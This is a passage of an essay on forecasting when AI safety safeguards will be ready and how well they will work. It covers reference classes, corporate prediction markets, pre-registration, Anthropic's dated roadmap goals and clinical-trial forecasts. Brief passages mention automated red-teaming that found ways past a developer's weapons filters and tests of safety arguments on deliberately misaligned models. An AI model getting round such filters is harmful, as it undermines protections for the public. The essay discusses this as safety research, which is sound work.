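The median forecast is therefore twelve weeks, and the team has about a 20% chance of finishing in eight.

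The coordinator waits until then to consider what is special about the new project, because starting with the team's own account would make the planning fallacy more likely. If the team says it can reuse code from an earlier tool, she should find out whether the late teams had expected similar savings. If they had, the overruns already reflect those expectations, and the forecast stays at twelve weeks. If they hadn't, she might move the median to eleven weeks and write down why.

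The class should also include abandoned projects. If two more teams gave up, their projects count as later than all the others. This raises the median ratio for the twelve projects to about 1.7 and the forecast to more than thirteen weeks. Ten cases also give only a rough estimate. If two of the ten finished on time, the long-run share of on-time projects could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

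A team may also learn to exploit the method. If it knows that the coordinator will multiply its estimate by 1.5 and it wants her to announce eight weeks, it can estimate five and a third. She can guard against this by checking how many weeks each of the past projects took, since the new team can't change those figures.

### When there are few comparable projects

The first safeguard of its kind has no obvious reference class, but much of the work on it is ordinary. A developer that has never built a particular filter may still have records of how long it takes to hire outside testers, collect training examples and get a legal review. The coordinator can forecast those tasks from the records and use judgment only for the new part.

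A simple simulation works better than adding up the median times, which would usually give too low a total because long delays are more common than early finishes. She picks one past duration at random for each part, adds them up, repeats this a few thousand times and takes the median of the totals. The result will still look too certain if one problem, such as a shortage of engineers, can delay several parts at once.

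Another approach is to use several imperfect reference classes and see how much the resulting estimates differ. The company's software projects might imply a 40% chance of finishing on time, while its earlier safeguards imply 15%. An average would hide this gap, so the coordinator should report both figures and say which class she thinks is the closer match.

With only a handful of cases, the raw share of past successes can mislead. If all four earlier safeguards were late, the share on time is 0%, but the next one could still be on time. A common correction, the rule of succession, estimates the chance of success after s successes in n cases as (s + 1) / (n + 2). For the four late safeguards it gives 1/6, or about 17%. With no cases it gives 50%, which reflects only a lack of information. The rule assumes that the new case resembles the old ones and that every success rate was equally plausible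 to begin with, so its estimate is only a starting point.

Forecasts of capabilities often have a better basis than forecasts of safety readiness, because test results form trends that a forecaster can extend, as Russell and Norvig did with chess ratings. For safety readiness, the most useful step may be to start recording the first estimate and the actual finishing date for every safeguard now. A developer that does this will have a small reference class within a couple of years.

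### Prediction markets inside companies

A prediction market combines many people's forecasts through trading. A company might issue a contract that pays $1 if the filter is ready by 1 March and nothing otherwise. If the contract trades at 40 cents, the price implies a chance of about 40%. Someone who believes the chance is 60% expects to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Traders don't have to voice an unwelcome forecast in a meeting, and those who know more have a reason to trade more.

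The main evidence from real companies comes from *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), which studied markets at Google, Ford and a large basic-materials company called Firm X in the paper. At all three, the markets were more accurate than the company's experts, with a mean squared error up to 25% lower. An earlier draft (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) gives more detail.

| Company | Who could trade | Main subjects | Bias |
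|---|---|---|---|
| Google | All employees | Quarterly goals, such as deadlines and user numbers | Too optimistic about deadlines |
| Ford | Staff in marketing, engineering and design | Weekly sales; the appeal of new car features | Sales forecasts nearly unbiased; features overrated |
| Firm X | 58 invited employees | Prices, economic figures, politics | Almost none |

The 25% improvement was at Ford, whose professional forecasters predict weekly sales so that the company can plan production. It is impressive, but with only 13 weeks of data, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. The markets at Google and Firm X were compared with weaker "expert forecasts," which were mostly the ranges and thresholds that knowledgeable staff had chosen when setting up the contracts.

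Google advised staff to set targets that they would meet 65% of the time, so it officially accepted that they would miss some. Traders still overestimated how often projects would finish on schedule, the outcome employees had most control over. They showed no significant optimism about product quality or demand, and leaned towards pessimism about outside news.

Members of a project's team and their friends made about 10% of the trades, usually on the optimistic side. Newly hired employees were optimistic too, perhaps because they hadn't yet learned that a deadline at Google was a goal, not a forecast. Experienced engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money, as did traders with good past results, who bet against the bias. Between 2005 and 2007 the optimism faded, as traders learned and the less skilled ones dropped out.

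On days when Google's shares rose by 2%, contracts on good outcomes traded 3 to 4 percentage points higher, and the effect was gone within two days. A passing good mood explains this better than a strategy would, so the optimism can't have come only from team members trying to impress management, though some of it may have. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) also found, in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, that people who sat within a few feet of one another traded alike. A hundred traders in a few rooms may therefore provide far fewer than a hundred independent opinions.

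The markets did bring bad news to senior management. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders kept betting that it would fail again. An executive told a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Management then changed its plans for the team and the kind of candidate it wanted, and filled the post that quarter. The hire was good for Google, but it made the market's pessimistic forecast look wrong.

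An AI developer would find it harder to run such markets. Google kept some projects out of its markets because too few employees could know about them, and information about dangerous capabilities is often even more secret. Restricting a market to twenty people leaves fewer traders to correct one another. Firm X's small market was accurate, but its invited traders averaged 220 trades each and bet on things like commodity prices, which they couldn't influence or take credit for.

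Companies have also struggled to keep their markets going. According to Information Transfer Economics (2015), the economist Robin Hanson commented that the companies in the study had discontinued theirs. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021) note in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* that Google later started a new one. Letting employees bet on public markets instead would be a mistake. Bandy, Fox and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Stay Ahead of the Risk That Your Insiders Could Trade* that these bets can reveal confidential plans, such as a launch date, and may tempt employees to manipulate events to win.

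### How wishful bets mislead other traders

Defenders of prediction markets argue that biased traders lose money to unbiased ones, whose trades correct the price. This can work when traders want different outcomes, as in election markets, where each candidate's supporters bet against the other's. At a company where nearly everyone owns shares and wants the launch, traders' biases don't cancel out.

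Seybert and Bloomfield (2009), in *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, created such a situation in a laboratory. Thirty-two students in groups of four traded securities worth between $0 and $100 in play money. The value depended on two random numbers, and each student knew only one, so they had to infer the other from how the rest of the group traded. In some rounds the whole group earned a bonus if the value was high, and in others if it was low. Closing prices were $4.20 higher when everyone wanted a high value, although this difference was only just statistically significant. The estimates of the value that students gave after trading were $3.63 higher, a much more reliable result.

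In a second experiment, they traced how this happens using decks of red and black cards. The first group knew roughly what share of each deck was red. They earned 50 cents if a card of a particular colour came up, and they could also bet on either colour. Their stated probabilities were accurate, but they put 69% of the money they bet on the colour that would earn them the 50 cents. Three later groups were told nothing about the decks and saw only what the first group had done.

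| What the later group saw | Money bet on the wanted colour | Average error in favour of the wanted colour |
|---|---|---|
| The first group's bets | 83.5% | 5.5 percentage points |
| The first group's stated probabilities | 56.4% | −0.5 |
| Both | 67.8% | 0.2 |

People who saw only the bets took them as information and became too hopeful, even though nobody in the first group had held a false belief. The error disappeared when people could see the stated probabilities, which suggests that a company market could easily be improved by asking traders for a probability before they trade and publishing the average next to the price. However, the experiment used simple decks with known odds, and in a real company the stated probabilities might be biased as well.

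The same problem can arise without a market. If an executive sees the sales team signing up customers for March, she may conclude that the team knows something about the filter's progress, when it has only heard the target date.

### When a crowd bets on someone else's goal

Lab studies suggest that observers are less optimistic about a person's plans than the person is, so a crowd of outsiders should correct an insider's optimism. Chen and colleagues tested this on Manifold, a website where anyone can open a prediction market and others trade with play money. They analysed 6,150 markets in which 1,660 people had asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday, and compared them with 6,272 markets that other users had opened on outside events, such as elections and sports.

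| | People's own futures | Outside events |
|---|---|---|
| Average final price | 49.4% | 42.8% |
| Share that came true | 45.0% | 41.9% |
| Overstatement (percentage points) | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Overstatement when the price was between 20% and 80% | 9.4 | 1.2 |
| Share of the price's movement towards the truth that came from the market's creator | 38% | 9% |

Some of the difference arose because the two kinds of market differed in size, length and price. When Chen and colleagues compared markets similar in these respects, a difference of 2.2 points remained. When they compared markets that the same people had opened about themselves and about the world, the difference was 1.9 points, so a tendency for optimistic people to open more markets about themselves doesn't fully explain it.

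The overstatement was absent at the start, when nearly all the markets stood at the default price of 50%. It appeared within a day of trading and was largest a week before the market closed. On the first day, traders lowered the price of outside events by 4.5 points, towards the rate at which such events usually happen. They lowered the price of people's goals by only 0.8 points, although those also came true less than half the time. People's trades on their own goals can't explain the overstatement, because it was even larger in markets where the person never traded.

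Traders didn't make the same mistake when a question named something the person wouldn't want, such as falling ill or breaking a streak. They lowered those prices by 6.4 points on the first day, and the final prices were close to correct. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the traders shared the person's hopes or treated the stated goal as evidence of what would happen because they had nothing else to go on. There were only 294 such markets, and the difference between them and the other personal markets isn't statistically reliable after correcting for the number of tests.

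Much of the correction came from the person's own trades, and nearly half of that came on the last day, when she presumably knew how things were going. She also often decided whether the goal counted as met. On the first day, her trades had on balance pushed the price up, which helps reconcile the study with Google's experience, where project members bet too optimistically. Insiders may be hopeful at the start and still be the first to learn that the goal won't be met.

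The study used play money and a particular online community, and a gap of two to four points is small next to the errors that matter in a launch decision. Bias was also a smaller problem than how poorly the prices separated the goals people would meet from those they wouldn't. The Brier score for these goals was 0.105, much worse than the 0.049 for outside events. When Chen and colleagues used older markets to correct the prices of newer ones, the score improved by only 1.5%, possibly by chance. Traders who had interacted with the person before did no better than strangers.

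A developer can't assume that outside forecasters will correct an insider's optimism. If they know only that the company intends to have a filter by 1 March, they have no reference class or inside information, and may treat the target as a sign that the date is realistic. They need the record of past safeguards, the current test results and the team lead's own probability, updated every week or two. No one has tested whether providing these would remove the bias. On the prediction market Manifold, traders could already see a person's earlier record, and combining that record with the market price didn't improve the forecasts.

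### AI models as forecasters

An AI model's forecasts can be biased even though it has no stake in the outcome. It still has advantages as a forecaster because it owns no shares, isn't up for promotion, can't be penalized for a pessimistic answer, and can read every test report in an afternoon.

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested 16 models from eight providers on 60 scenarios, such as whether a student passes an exam. Each model was asked for the percent chance of success and, separately, the percent chance of failure. The score is the sum of the two answers minus 100, so consistent answers score 0. The paper calls positive scores optimistic and negative ones pessimistic. Fourteen models had positive scores, from 4.2 to 16.6. The other two, both from Anthropic, were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7.

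The formula doesn't justify these labels. A model that answers 55% for success and 55% for failure scores +10 and counts as optimistic, although it favours neither outcome. A model that answers 90% and 10% scores 0, even if 90% is too optimistic. A positive score means that a model overrates whichever outcome it is asked about. That is a serious fault in a forecaster and a good reason to ask every question both ways, but it isn't optimism. Cho and Koshiyama also compare the average answer to each version with 50%. This is better evidence of whether a model leans towards success or failure, but only if 50% is about right for these scenarios. Nobody knows whether it is, because the scenarios are invented and have no outcomes.

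Cho and Koshiyama also tried warning OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asking it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%, a drop equal to about a third of its score of 10. However, they tested the warning on only one model, and without known outcomes they couldn't tell whether the lower estimates were better.

When a scenario stated the usual success rate, every model repeated it and the inconsistency disappeared. A developer should therefore give the model a reference class whenever it has one, though the model then adds little. The rest of the briefing also has a large effect. Including a favourable sentence instead of an unfavourable one, for example about a founder's experience, moved GPT-5.4's estimates by 20.5 points and Claude Sonnet's by 25.8. Some movement is reasonable, since experience is evidence, but a project team that writes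 the briefing can largely determine the forecast.

Models can also underestimate progress. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on whether described scientific advances would happen by a given date. The models were right about half the time, and always answering "no" would have done better. They also expected advances later than they came, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 12.6 months for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of this gap comes from the test's design, which includes only advances published by March 2026 and so leaves out later ones that the models expected sooner. All six models are older than the leading ones of December 2026, which may forecast better. Still, a developer that relied on forecasts like these for its capability timelines could fail to have safeguards ready in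 time.

The hardest case is a developer's own model judging that developer's safeguards. OptimismBench did not test this; its scenarios cover everyday life, study, projects, business, policy and health. But its results give some reason for caution, because the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant lowered scores in all five pairs of Qwen models and raised them in all four pairs of Llama models. A developer's training choices can therefore shift its model's probabilities without anyone intending it. Training a model to speak well of the company's products might also unintentionally shift its forecasts about them.

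Using several developers' models would help, but few companies will send confidential test results to a competitor. They can instead run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers. The coordinator should write one neutral briefing that leaves out the company's name and ask for the chances of both success and failure. She should also set the wording and the number of runs in advance, because otherwise a manager who dislikes a model's answer can keep rephrasing the question until he gets an answer he likes.

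## Recording forecasts before the result and scoring them afterwards

Pre-registration means putting a forecast, its question and its test in a dated record before anyone knows the result. Without that record, a manager who couldn't reword the question before the forecast could still reinterpret it after the result. If the developer expected a filter to "work" and it blocks 91% of attacks, he could decide that 91% is what everyone meant. Once a developer has enough pre-registered forecasts, it can score its forecasters and check whether their forecasts lean towards what the company wants.

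### A record for one safeguard test

In the filter example, a forecaster on a separate risk team might start this record in January, before the outside testers begin.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the filter block at least 95% of the harmful requests that outside testers send from 8 to 19 February? |
| Forecast | 45% |
| Forecaster and date | Forecaster 3, 14 January |
| Stake | The company wants "yes"; the forecaster gets no launch bonus but owns shares |
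| Evidence seen | An internal test in which the filter blocked 188 of 200 requests; results for two earlier filters; the 1 March target |
| Resolution rule | A request counts as blocked if the answer contains nothing from the resolver's list of dangerous steps, which she finishes by 7 February. Only the version running on 8 February counts. The question is void if the testers send fewer than 300 requests |
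| Resolver | A biologist in internal audit, who doesn't see the forecasts |
| Sealed copy | With the secretary of the board, 14 January |
| Changes | 2 February: the forecaster goes up to 60%, because the engineers have retrained the filter |

Most arguments after the test would be about the word "blocked". An answer might leave out nine steps of a recipe and include the tenth, and the engineers and the testers would have reason to count it in opposite ways. The developer can try out a rule beforehand by inventing a few borderline results and asking two outsiders to judge each one independently. If they disagree, the question needs rewriting.

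Neither the engineers nor the testers should decide whether a forecast came true, since both have a stake in the answer. OpenAI's claim to have built an AI research intern would have been more convincing if, in October 2025, the company had published a rule for what would count as one and let someone else apply it.

The evidence field helps to explain a bad forecast. If the filter fails badly and the forecaster had seen only the January test, the developer probably needs more testing. If she had also heard that a tester broke the filter last week, her judgment is more likely to be the problem. The field also shows whether she knew the target date, which may have anchored her forecast.

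A developer that wants to keep a forecast secret can publish a hash of the file, a short string of characters calculated from its contents. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the hash to check whether the developer altered the text. But the developer could publish hashes of two files, one forecasting 20% and the other 80%, and later reveal only the one that looks better. To prevent this, it should number its records in one continuous list and give an outsider the whole list.

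Changing a forecast is fine if the old one stays in the record. The developer then has to decide how to score both. If only the last forecast counts, people can wait until the answer is nearly obvious. One solution is to weight each forecast by the number of days it stood. Our forecaster said 45% for 19 days and 60% for the six days before the test began. If the filter passes, her Brier score is

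(19 × 0.55² + 6 × 0.40²) / 25 = 0.27,

compared with 0.16 for the final forecast alone.

### Registration in medicine and psychology

Most of the evidence on pre-registration comes from science, where researchers record a question and a test in advance, but usually not a probability. It therefore concerns what happens when people can no longer choose the question after seeing the result.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later (8%). None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, whereas all of the later ones had been registered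 on a government website where researchers must name their main outcome.

Naming the main outcome in advance matters because a trial measures many things. Under the usual statistical test, a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on any one measure. If researchers can choose among ten unrelated measures, the chance that at least one appears to improve is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. Before 2000, almost a quarter of the papers didn't specify a main outcome. Among the 25 registered trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If researchers could have presented those benefits as the main result, the later trials might have looked almost as successful as the earlier ones.

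Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the decline. Later trials might have compared new drugs with effective treatments, which are harder to beat than a placebo, but the share using placebos hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% afterwards). The drugs might also have been weaker, since approvals of new heart drugs had been falling, but they think this unlikely because nearly all the trials tested treatments that earlier research had already studied. They give more weight to the possibility that ordinary care had improved so much that a new treatment could add little. Another possible explanation is that the institute had become more involved in designing and running trials.

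Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the registry, so those researchers can't have registered when they started. Registering partway through could still have stopped them from switching outcomes at the end, but the late registration makes it harder to credit registration with the whole change. Large trials also often find no significant benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials, and only 33 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. I think registration probably explains part of the drop from 57% to 8%, but nobody can say how much.

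Psychology has a stricter form of registration, the registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and decides before the results exist whether to publish the study. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that the results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary papers and 44% of 71 registered reports.

Researchers can't tailor a hypothesis to the results of a registered report, and journals can't reject the study because its results are dull. Scheel and colleagues think one or both of these effects plausibly explain part of the gap. Psychologists may also choose the format for ideas they doubt, which would lower the share of positive results even if registration had no effect. In 2019, Schäfer and Schwarz found a smaller gap between preregistered psychology papers (64%) and others (79%). Most ordinary preregistration comes without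 a promise to publish, so that promise may matter as much as recording the hypothesis in advance.

A developer can tailor its results in the same way, for example by testing a filter against twelve kinds of attack and announcing only the eight results that went well. Registering the tests beforehand prevents this, provided the developer also promises to report every result. Registration can't make the forecasts less over-optimistic, but it lets someone check afterwards how far off they were.

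### Predicting a model before training it

AI developers already forecast a model's loss with great precision. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that it had used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's final loss and its score on a set of coding problems. Large training runs are expensive, so these forecasts help a developer judge in advance whether a run will be worth the money.

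Such forecasts usually rely on scaling laws. A developer trains a series of small models, plots their loss against the computing power used to train them and extends the curve to the large model. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) also describes methods that extend a run's own early results, and newer ones that use more information about the run as it proceeds. A record should state when the developer made the forecast, because predicting the loss is harder before a run starts than halfway through.

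A recent public example comes from Marin, an open project that trains language models. Before training a model with 129 billion parameters, the team predicted that its loss would be 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The run had finished about a month later, and according to a summary published with the post, the team "beat" the prediction.

A forecast that turns out too high is wrong, even if the same result would have beaten a target. People who train a model want a low loss, and they can look good by predicting a high one and then doing better. Without a range, readers can't tell whether the result should have surprised the team. A team could discourage inflated forecasts by registering an 80% range for every run. About one result in ten should then fall below the range and one in ten above it. If half fell below it, the team's forecasts would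 be too cautious.

Scores on particular tasks are harder to predict than loss. A common method predicts the loss first, then estimates the task score from it. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) instead tried to predict a model's success rate directly from computing power. The researchers chose a finished model with 12 billion parameters, fitted a curve only to models trained with less computing power, and compared its prediction with the known result. They repeated this with different limits on the computing power of the models used to fit the curve. The forecasts were useful if some of those models had used at least about a hundredth of the target's computing power. If all of them had used less, the errors grew and the curve became unreliable.

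This kind of test, called a backtest, is an easy way to compare methods, but it is weaker evidence than a registered forecast. Researchers who know the answer can unintentionally choose a method that happens to fit it.

Loss is also only loosely related to what a safety team needs to know. The computer reports it when training ends, so nobody has to interpret it, but two models with the same loss may differ in how much they could help someone make a weapon. A developer could forecast something more relevant by recording the score it expects on each test of dangerous abilities, with a range, before running the test. Google DeepMind's hired forecasters did something similar in 2024, and METR asked Anthropic for more predictions of this kind in 2025. Results far from the forecasts would be a sign that the developer doesn't understand its models as well as it thought.

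### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is the closest thing to a public register of safety readiness at a leading developer. It lists goals, not forecasts, but the company states how confident it is about some of them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the wording of each finished or altered goal as it stood on a given date. The table gives the outcomes as the company reports them. Dates are in 2026 unless marked otherwise.

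| Goal and date set | First target | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects (19 February) | 1 April | "Highly confident" | Met; reported on 2 April |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data (19 February) | 1 April | "Highly confident" | Met on 29 March |
| Publish policy proposals (19 February) | 1 July | None | Met; proposals dated June |
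| Check that training follows Claude's constitution (19 February) | 1 October | "High" for some parts, "moderate" for others | Changed on 10 July; retired on 19 October, partly done |
| Match outside bug hunters at getting past its weapons filters (19 February) | 1 January 2027 | "Moderate" | Met on 6 October |
| List the components, costs and timelines of an extremely secure research environment (2 April) | 15 May | None | Changed to 30 September; "broadly achieved" by then |
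| Build a prototype that ties a model's outputs to one specific model (2 April) | 30 September | None | Met, under a new name |

This is a good record, and other developers could copy the page's log of changes and the option to compare old and new versions. For nearly three months the main page gave the target for the secure environment as 15 September, a typing error that Anthropic corrected on 29 July. Readers could confirm from the log entry of 5 May that the real date was 30 September.

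Anthropic completed its bug-hunting goal almost three months early. It pays outsiders who find ways past its filters, and it wanted an internal method that did at least as well as all of them together. It built an automated system and compared it with the bounty programmes it had run between April and September. Across eight questions and three generations of filter, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. The system took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

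That looks like a success, but Anthropic's February goal was only to write a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and the company then judged that they were. A rule fixed in February, such as requiring an outside biologist to favor Anthropic's findings in at least half of the combinations, would have settled whether it had succeeded.

The success is weak evidence of how good Anthropic is at forecasting, because nobody can score "moderate confidence". One reader might take the phrase to mean 55% and another 85%.

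| Meaning of "moderate confidence" | Brier score if Anthropic meets the goal | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 85% | 0.02 | 0.72 |

The company could say afterwards that it had meant 85% if it succeeded, or 55% if it failed. It also wrote that it was confident it *can* achieve the goal, which is different from expecting to achieve it by 1 January. That statement could still have been true if the company had moved the engineers to other work and missed the date.

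Anthropic would have given readers much more information by publishing probabilities for two dates. If it had forecast a 25% chance of finishing by 1 October and a 65% chance by 1 January, those forecasts would have received Brier scores of 0.06 and 0.12 when it finished on 6 October. Scoring ten goals this way would begin to show whether the forecaster was too cautious, which a single goal can't do.

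The constitution goal is the hardest to judge. Claude's constitution is Anthropic's description of how its models should behave. As of October, the company had kept the public version up to date and was regularly using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in its assessments. It had tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than intended. It had also run a new check on a sample of its training data, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely.

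A register should record whether the event happened separately from whether the company had a good reason for the result, even though dropping a check that finds nothing may well be sensible. Anthropic's confidence levels may also have been the wrong way round. It had "high confidence" in the parts that didn't depend on interpretability, which seem to include the tests that fell short, and "moderate confidence" in the interpretability work that went well. Nobody can settle this, because the goal didn't define how much testing would be enough.

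Forecasts also appear in explanations of changes. In May, Anthropic wrote that it was sceptical that isolated computer networks would be feasible within one to two years. In October, it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". It may have changed its mind or been planning a narrower use. If Anthropic had defined its terms and given a probability in May, it could now learn something from that forecast.

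Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses verbal estimates, including the claim that catastrophic harm from a certain kind of hidden misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A forecast worded this way can be scored only if the company ties the phrase to a range of probabilities, such as 55% to 75%, and uses it consistently.

Anthropic could fix the roadmap without giving up its ambitious goals. Someone outside each project could add a probability, and the company could keep it in the unredacted version, which its full-time staff and board already see. Four of the current goals are due between 15 December 2026 and 15 January 2027, so there is still time to record forecasts for them.

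### Testing for contamination

A developer with a few dozen resolved forecasts can use the stake field in each record to examine whether people overstate the chance of outcomes they want. In this invented example, the developer sorts 40 forecasts into two groups.

| | Team wanted "yes" | Forecaster had no stake |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 20 | 20 |
| Average forecast | 75% | 60% |
| Came true | 11 (55%) | 11 (55%) |
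| Overstatement | 20 points | 5 points |

The teams that wanted a "yes" overstated its chances by 15 points more than the others did. This looks damning, but the outcomes of 20 events vary a lot by luck. The standard error measures how much a figure typically varies by chance. For the gap between two groups of n events, each with a 55% success rate, it is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / n + 0.55 × 0.45 / n).

With n = 20 this comes to 0.157, or about 16 points. The gap is slightly smaller than its standard error, so a company without any bias could easily produce it. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before taking it seriously. For a 15-point gap to reach that threshold, the standard error would have to fall to 7.5 points, which takes about 88 forecasts in each group.

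Even with 88 forecasts per group, a developer has only an even chance of detecting the bias if the true gap is 15 points, because the observed gap will be smaller than that about half the time. For an 80% chance, it needs about 170 per group. The formula also assumes that the events are independent. If one shortage of engineers delays ten safeguards, those ten results are closer to one independent result than to ten.

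The developer can get an answer much sooner by having the teams and the independent forecasters predict the same outcomes. Luck in the outcomes then affects both groups equally, so it cancels out of the gap between them. Suppose the teams average 75% and the independent forecasters 60% on the same 20 questions, and the differences between their answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the average difference is 20 / √20, or about 4.5 points, so a gap of 15 points is more than three standard errors.

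This shows that the two groups disagree systematically, but the teams might be right, since they know more about their projects. Only the outcomes can show which group is more accurate. If 11 of the 20 events happen, the success rate is 55%, with a standard error of about 11 points. The independent forecasters' 60% is within one standard error of that rate. The teams' 75% is 1.8 standard errors above it, which suggests that they were too optimistic but isn't conclusive.

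A gap also doesn't prove that wishing caused it. Unlike the researchers in the card experiments, a company can't randomly assign which outcome people want. Most questions on which a team wants a "yes" are about its own projects, so the planning fallacy could produce the same gap.

Questions on which the team hopes for a "no", such as "Will the testers find a serious flaw by June?", help distinguish wishful thinking from a habit of giving high probabilities to everything. A wishful team will set these probabilities too low, while a team with that habit will set them too high. The developer can combine these questions with ones on which the team hopes for a "yes" by measuring how far each forecast errs towards the answer the team wanted.

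The developer should also decide in advance when to run the test and which forecasts to include. Otherwise, a manager could check the numbers every month and stop at the first convincing or reassuring gap, choosing the result after seeing it.

If the test does find a bias, having someone else make the forecast is better than subtracting 15 points from every team's forecast. Teams that know about the deduction can add 15 points first, and on Manifold, adjusting prices based on past results barely improved their accuracy.

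### When the register itself misleads

A good average score may only mean that the questions were easy. If 19 of 20 events in a register happen, someone who answers 95% every time gets an excellent-looking Brier score of 0.0475 without needing any insight. Two of Anthropic's February goals were due within six weeks and involved writing an internal report and choosing projects to begin. It was reasonable to be "highly confident" about both, but meeting them was little evidence of forecasting skill. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complained that even the company's ambitious goals didn't seem ambitious.

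The coordinator can reduce this problem by taking questions from the developer's inventory of estimates instead of letting teams choose their own. She should also compare each forecaster with a simple rule on the same questions, such as always forecasting the past success rate. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.20 on questions where the rule scores 0.25 has shown more skill than one who scores 0.05 on questions where the rule also scores 0.05.

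Dropped questions are more dangerous, because projects in trouble are the most likely to change their plans. Suppose a developer registers one question for each of 20 safeguards, drops five questions and reports that 12 of the remaining 15 safeguards arrived on time. The reported rate is 80%, but the true rate is 60% if all five dropped safeguards would have been late. The developer should publish both figures and the reason for each removal. Even in medicine, promised results sometimes never appear. Kaplan and Irvin looked for the main results of 84 trials and found that 10 were unpublished.

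A forecast can also become ambiguous if it refers to a list that changes. Anthropic, for example, expects to have met "most of the goals listed above" by the time its systems can automate the work of top research teams. Since first publishing the list, the company has completed some goals, retired one and added others. Anyone scoring the forecast would have to decide which version of the list to use.

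A developer can still abandon a bad plan, as long as it discloses the change. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, assessed how closely early preregistered studies in psychology followed their plans. They point out that following the plan isn't always feasible or even desirable. Disclosure matters because few readers will look up the original plan to find the change themselves.

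The last problem is that a useful forecast may change the result. If the forecaster gives the filter a 40% chance of being ready on time, the manager may add four engineers, and the filter may be ready on time after all. Her warning helped the project but lowered her score, as happened to the Google traders whose pessimism helped management to fill a vacant post. A forecaster who expects this may start to predict what will happen after people react to her forecast, and then the manager no longer learns how likely a delay would be if he did nothing.

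Conditional forecasts solve much of this, because the coordinator scores only the forecast for the plan the manager follows. The developer will therefore learn less about plans it rarely chooses, such as ignoring a warning.

Keeping forecasts sealed until the result comes in would make their scores more reliable, because nobody could react to a forecast and change the result. For minor questions, such as how many bugs a routine review will find, this is an easy way to build up a track record. But when a forecast warns that a safeguard may fail, the people responsible need to see it at once, even if their response makes the forecast look wrong.

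## Estimating whether safeguards will work and be ready in time

The people who build a safeguard usually also estimate when it will be ready and how well it will work. AI developers have published too few numerical estimates for anyone to judge their accuracy. But doctors who run clinical trials are in a similar position, and researchers have compared those doctors' forecasts with the trial results.

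### Investigators' forecasts of their own trials

For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues wrote to the lead investigators of 4,443 new trials, and 740 replied. Each gave separate probabilities that their trial would show a statistically significant benefit on its main outcome, recruit as many patients as planned, and close by its registered date. The first forecast resembles estimating whether a safeguard will work, and the other two resemble estimating whether it will be ready in time.

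| Event | Trials with a known result | Average forecast | Happened | Investigators' Brier score | Score for always giving the usual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Closed on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

The investigators did no better than someone who always answers 50% (a score of 0.25) at predicting whether their treatments would work, and much worse at predicting recruitment and timing. The last column shows the score for always predicting the usual success rate, regardless of each trial's details. For the main outcome, Benjamin and colleagues put this rate at 48%, based on an earlier paper about how often experimental drugs pass each phase of testing. For recruitment and closing dates, they took it from thousands of trials registered in the same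 years. The usual rate for closing on time was 27%, twice the rate among the investigators' own trials but far below the 72% they predicted.

More than half of the investigators gave at least a 90% chance of full recruitment, and 22% gave at least a 90% chance of a significant benefit. Researchers often design a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit if the treatment works as well as they assume. Benjamin and colleagues point out that an investigator with a realistic design of this kind should rarely put the chance of a significant benefit above 80%.

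Investigators did have some idea of which treatments would work, but almost none of which trials would finish on time. In a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one unsuccessful trial, the investigator of the successful one had given the higher probability of success about 76% of the time for the main outcome, 64% for recruitment and 55% for timing. Guessing would give 50%.

Only one in six investigators replied, and nobody paid them for accuracy. Some may have wanted to sound confident despite private doubts. The study also can't distinguish wishful thinking from the planning fallacy.

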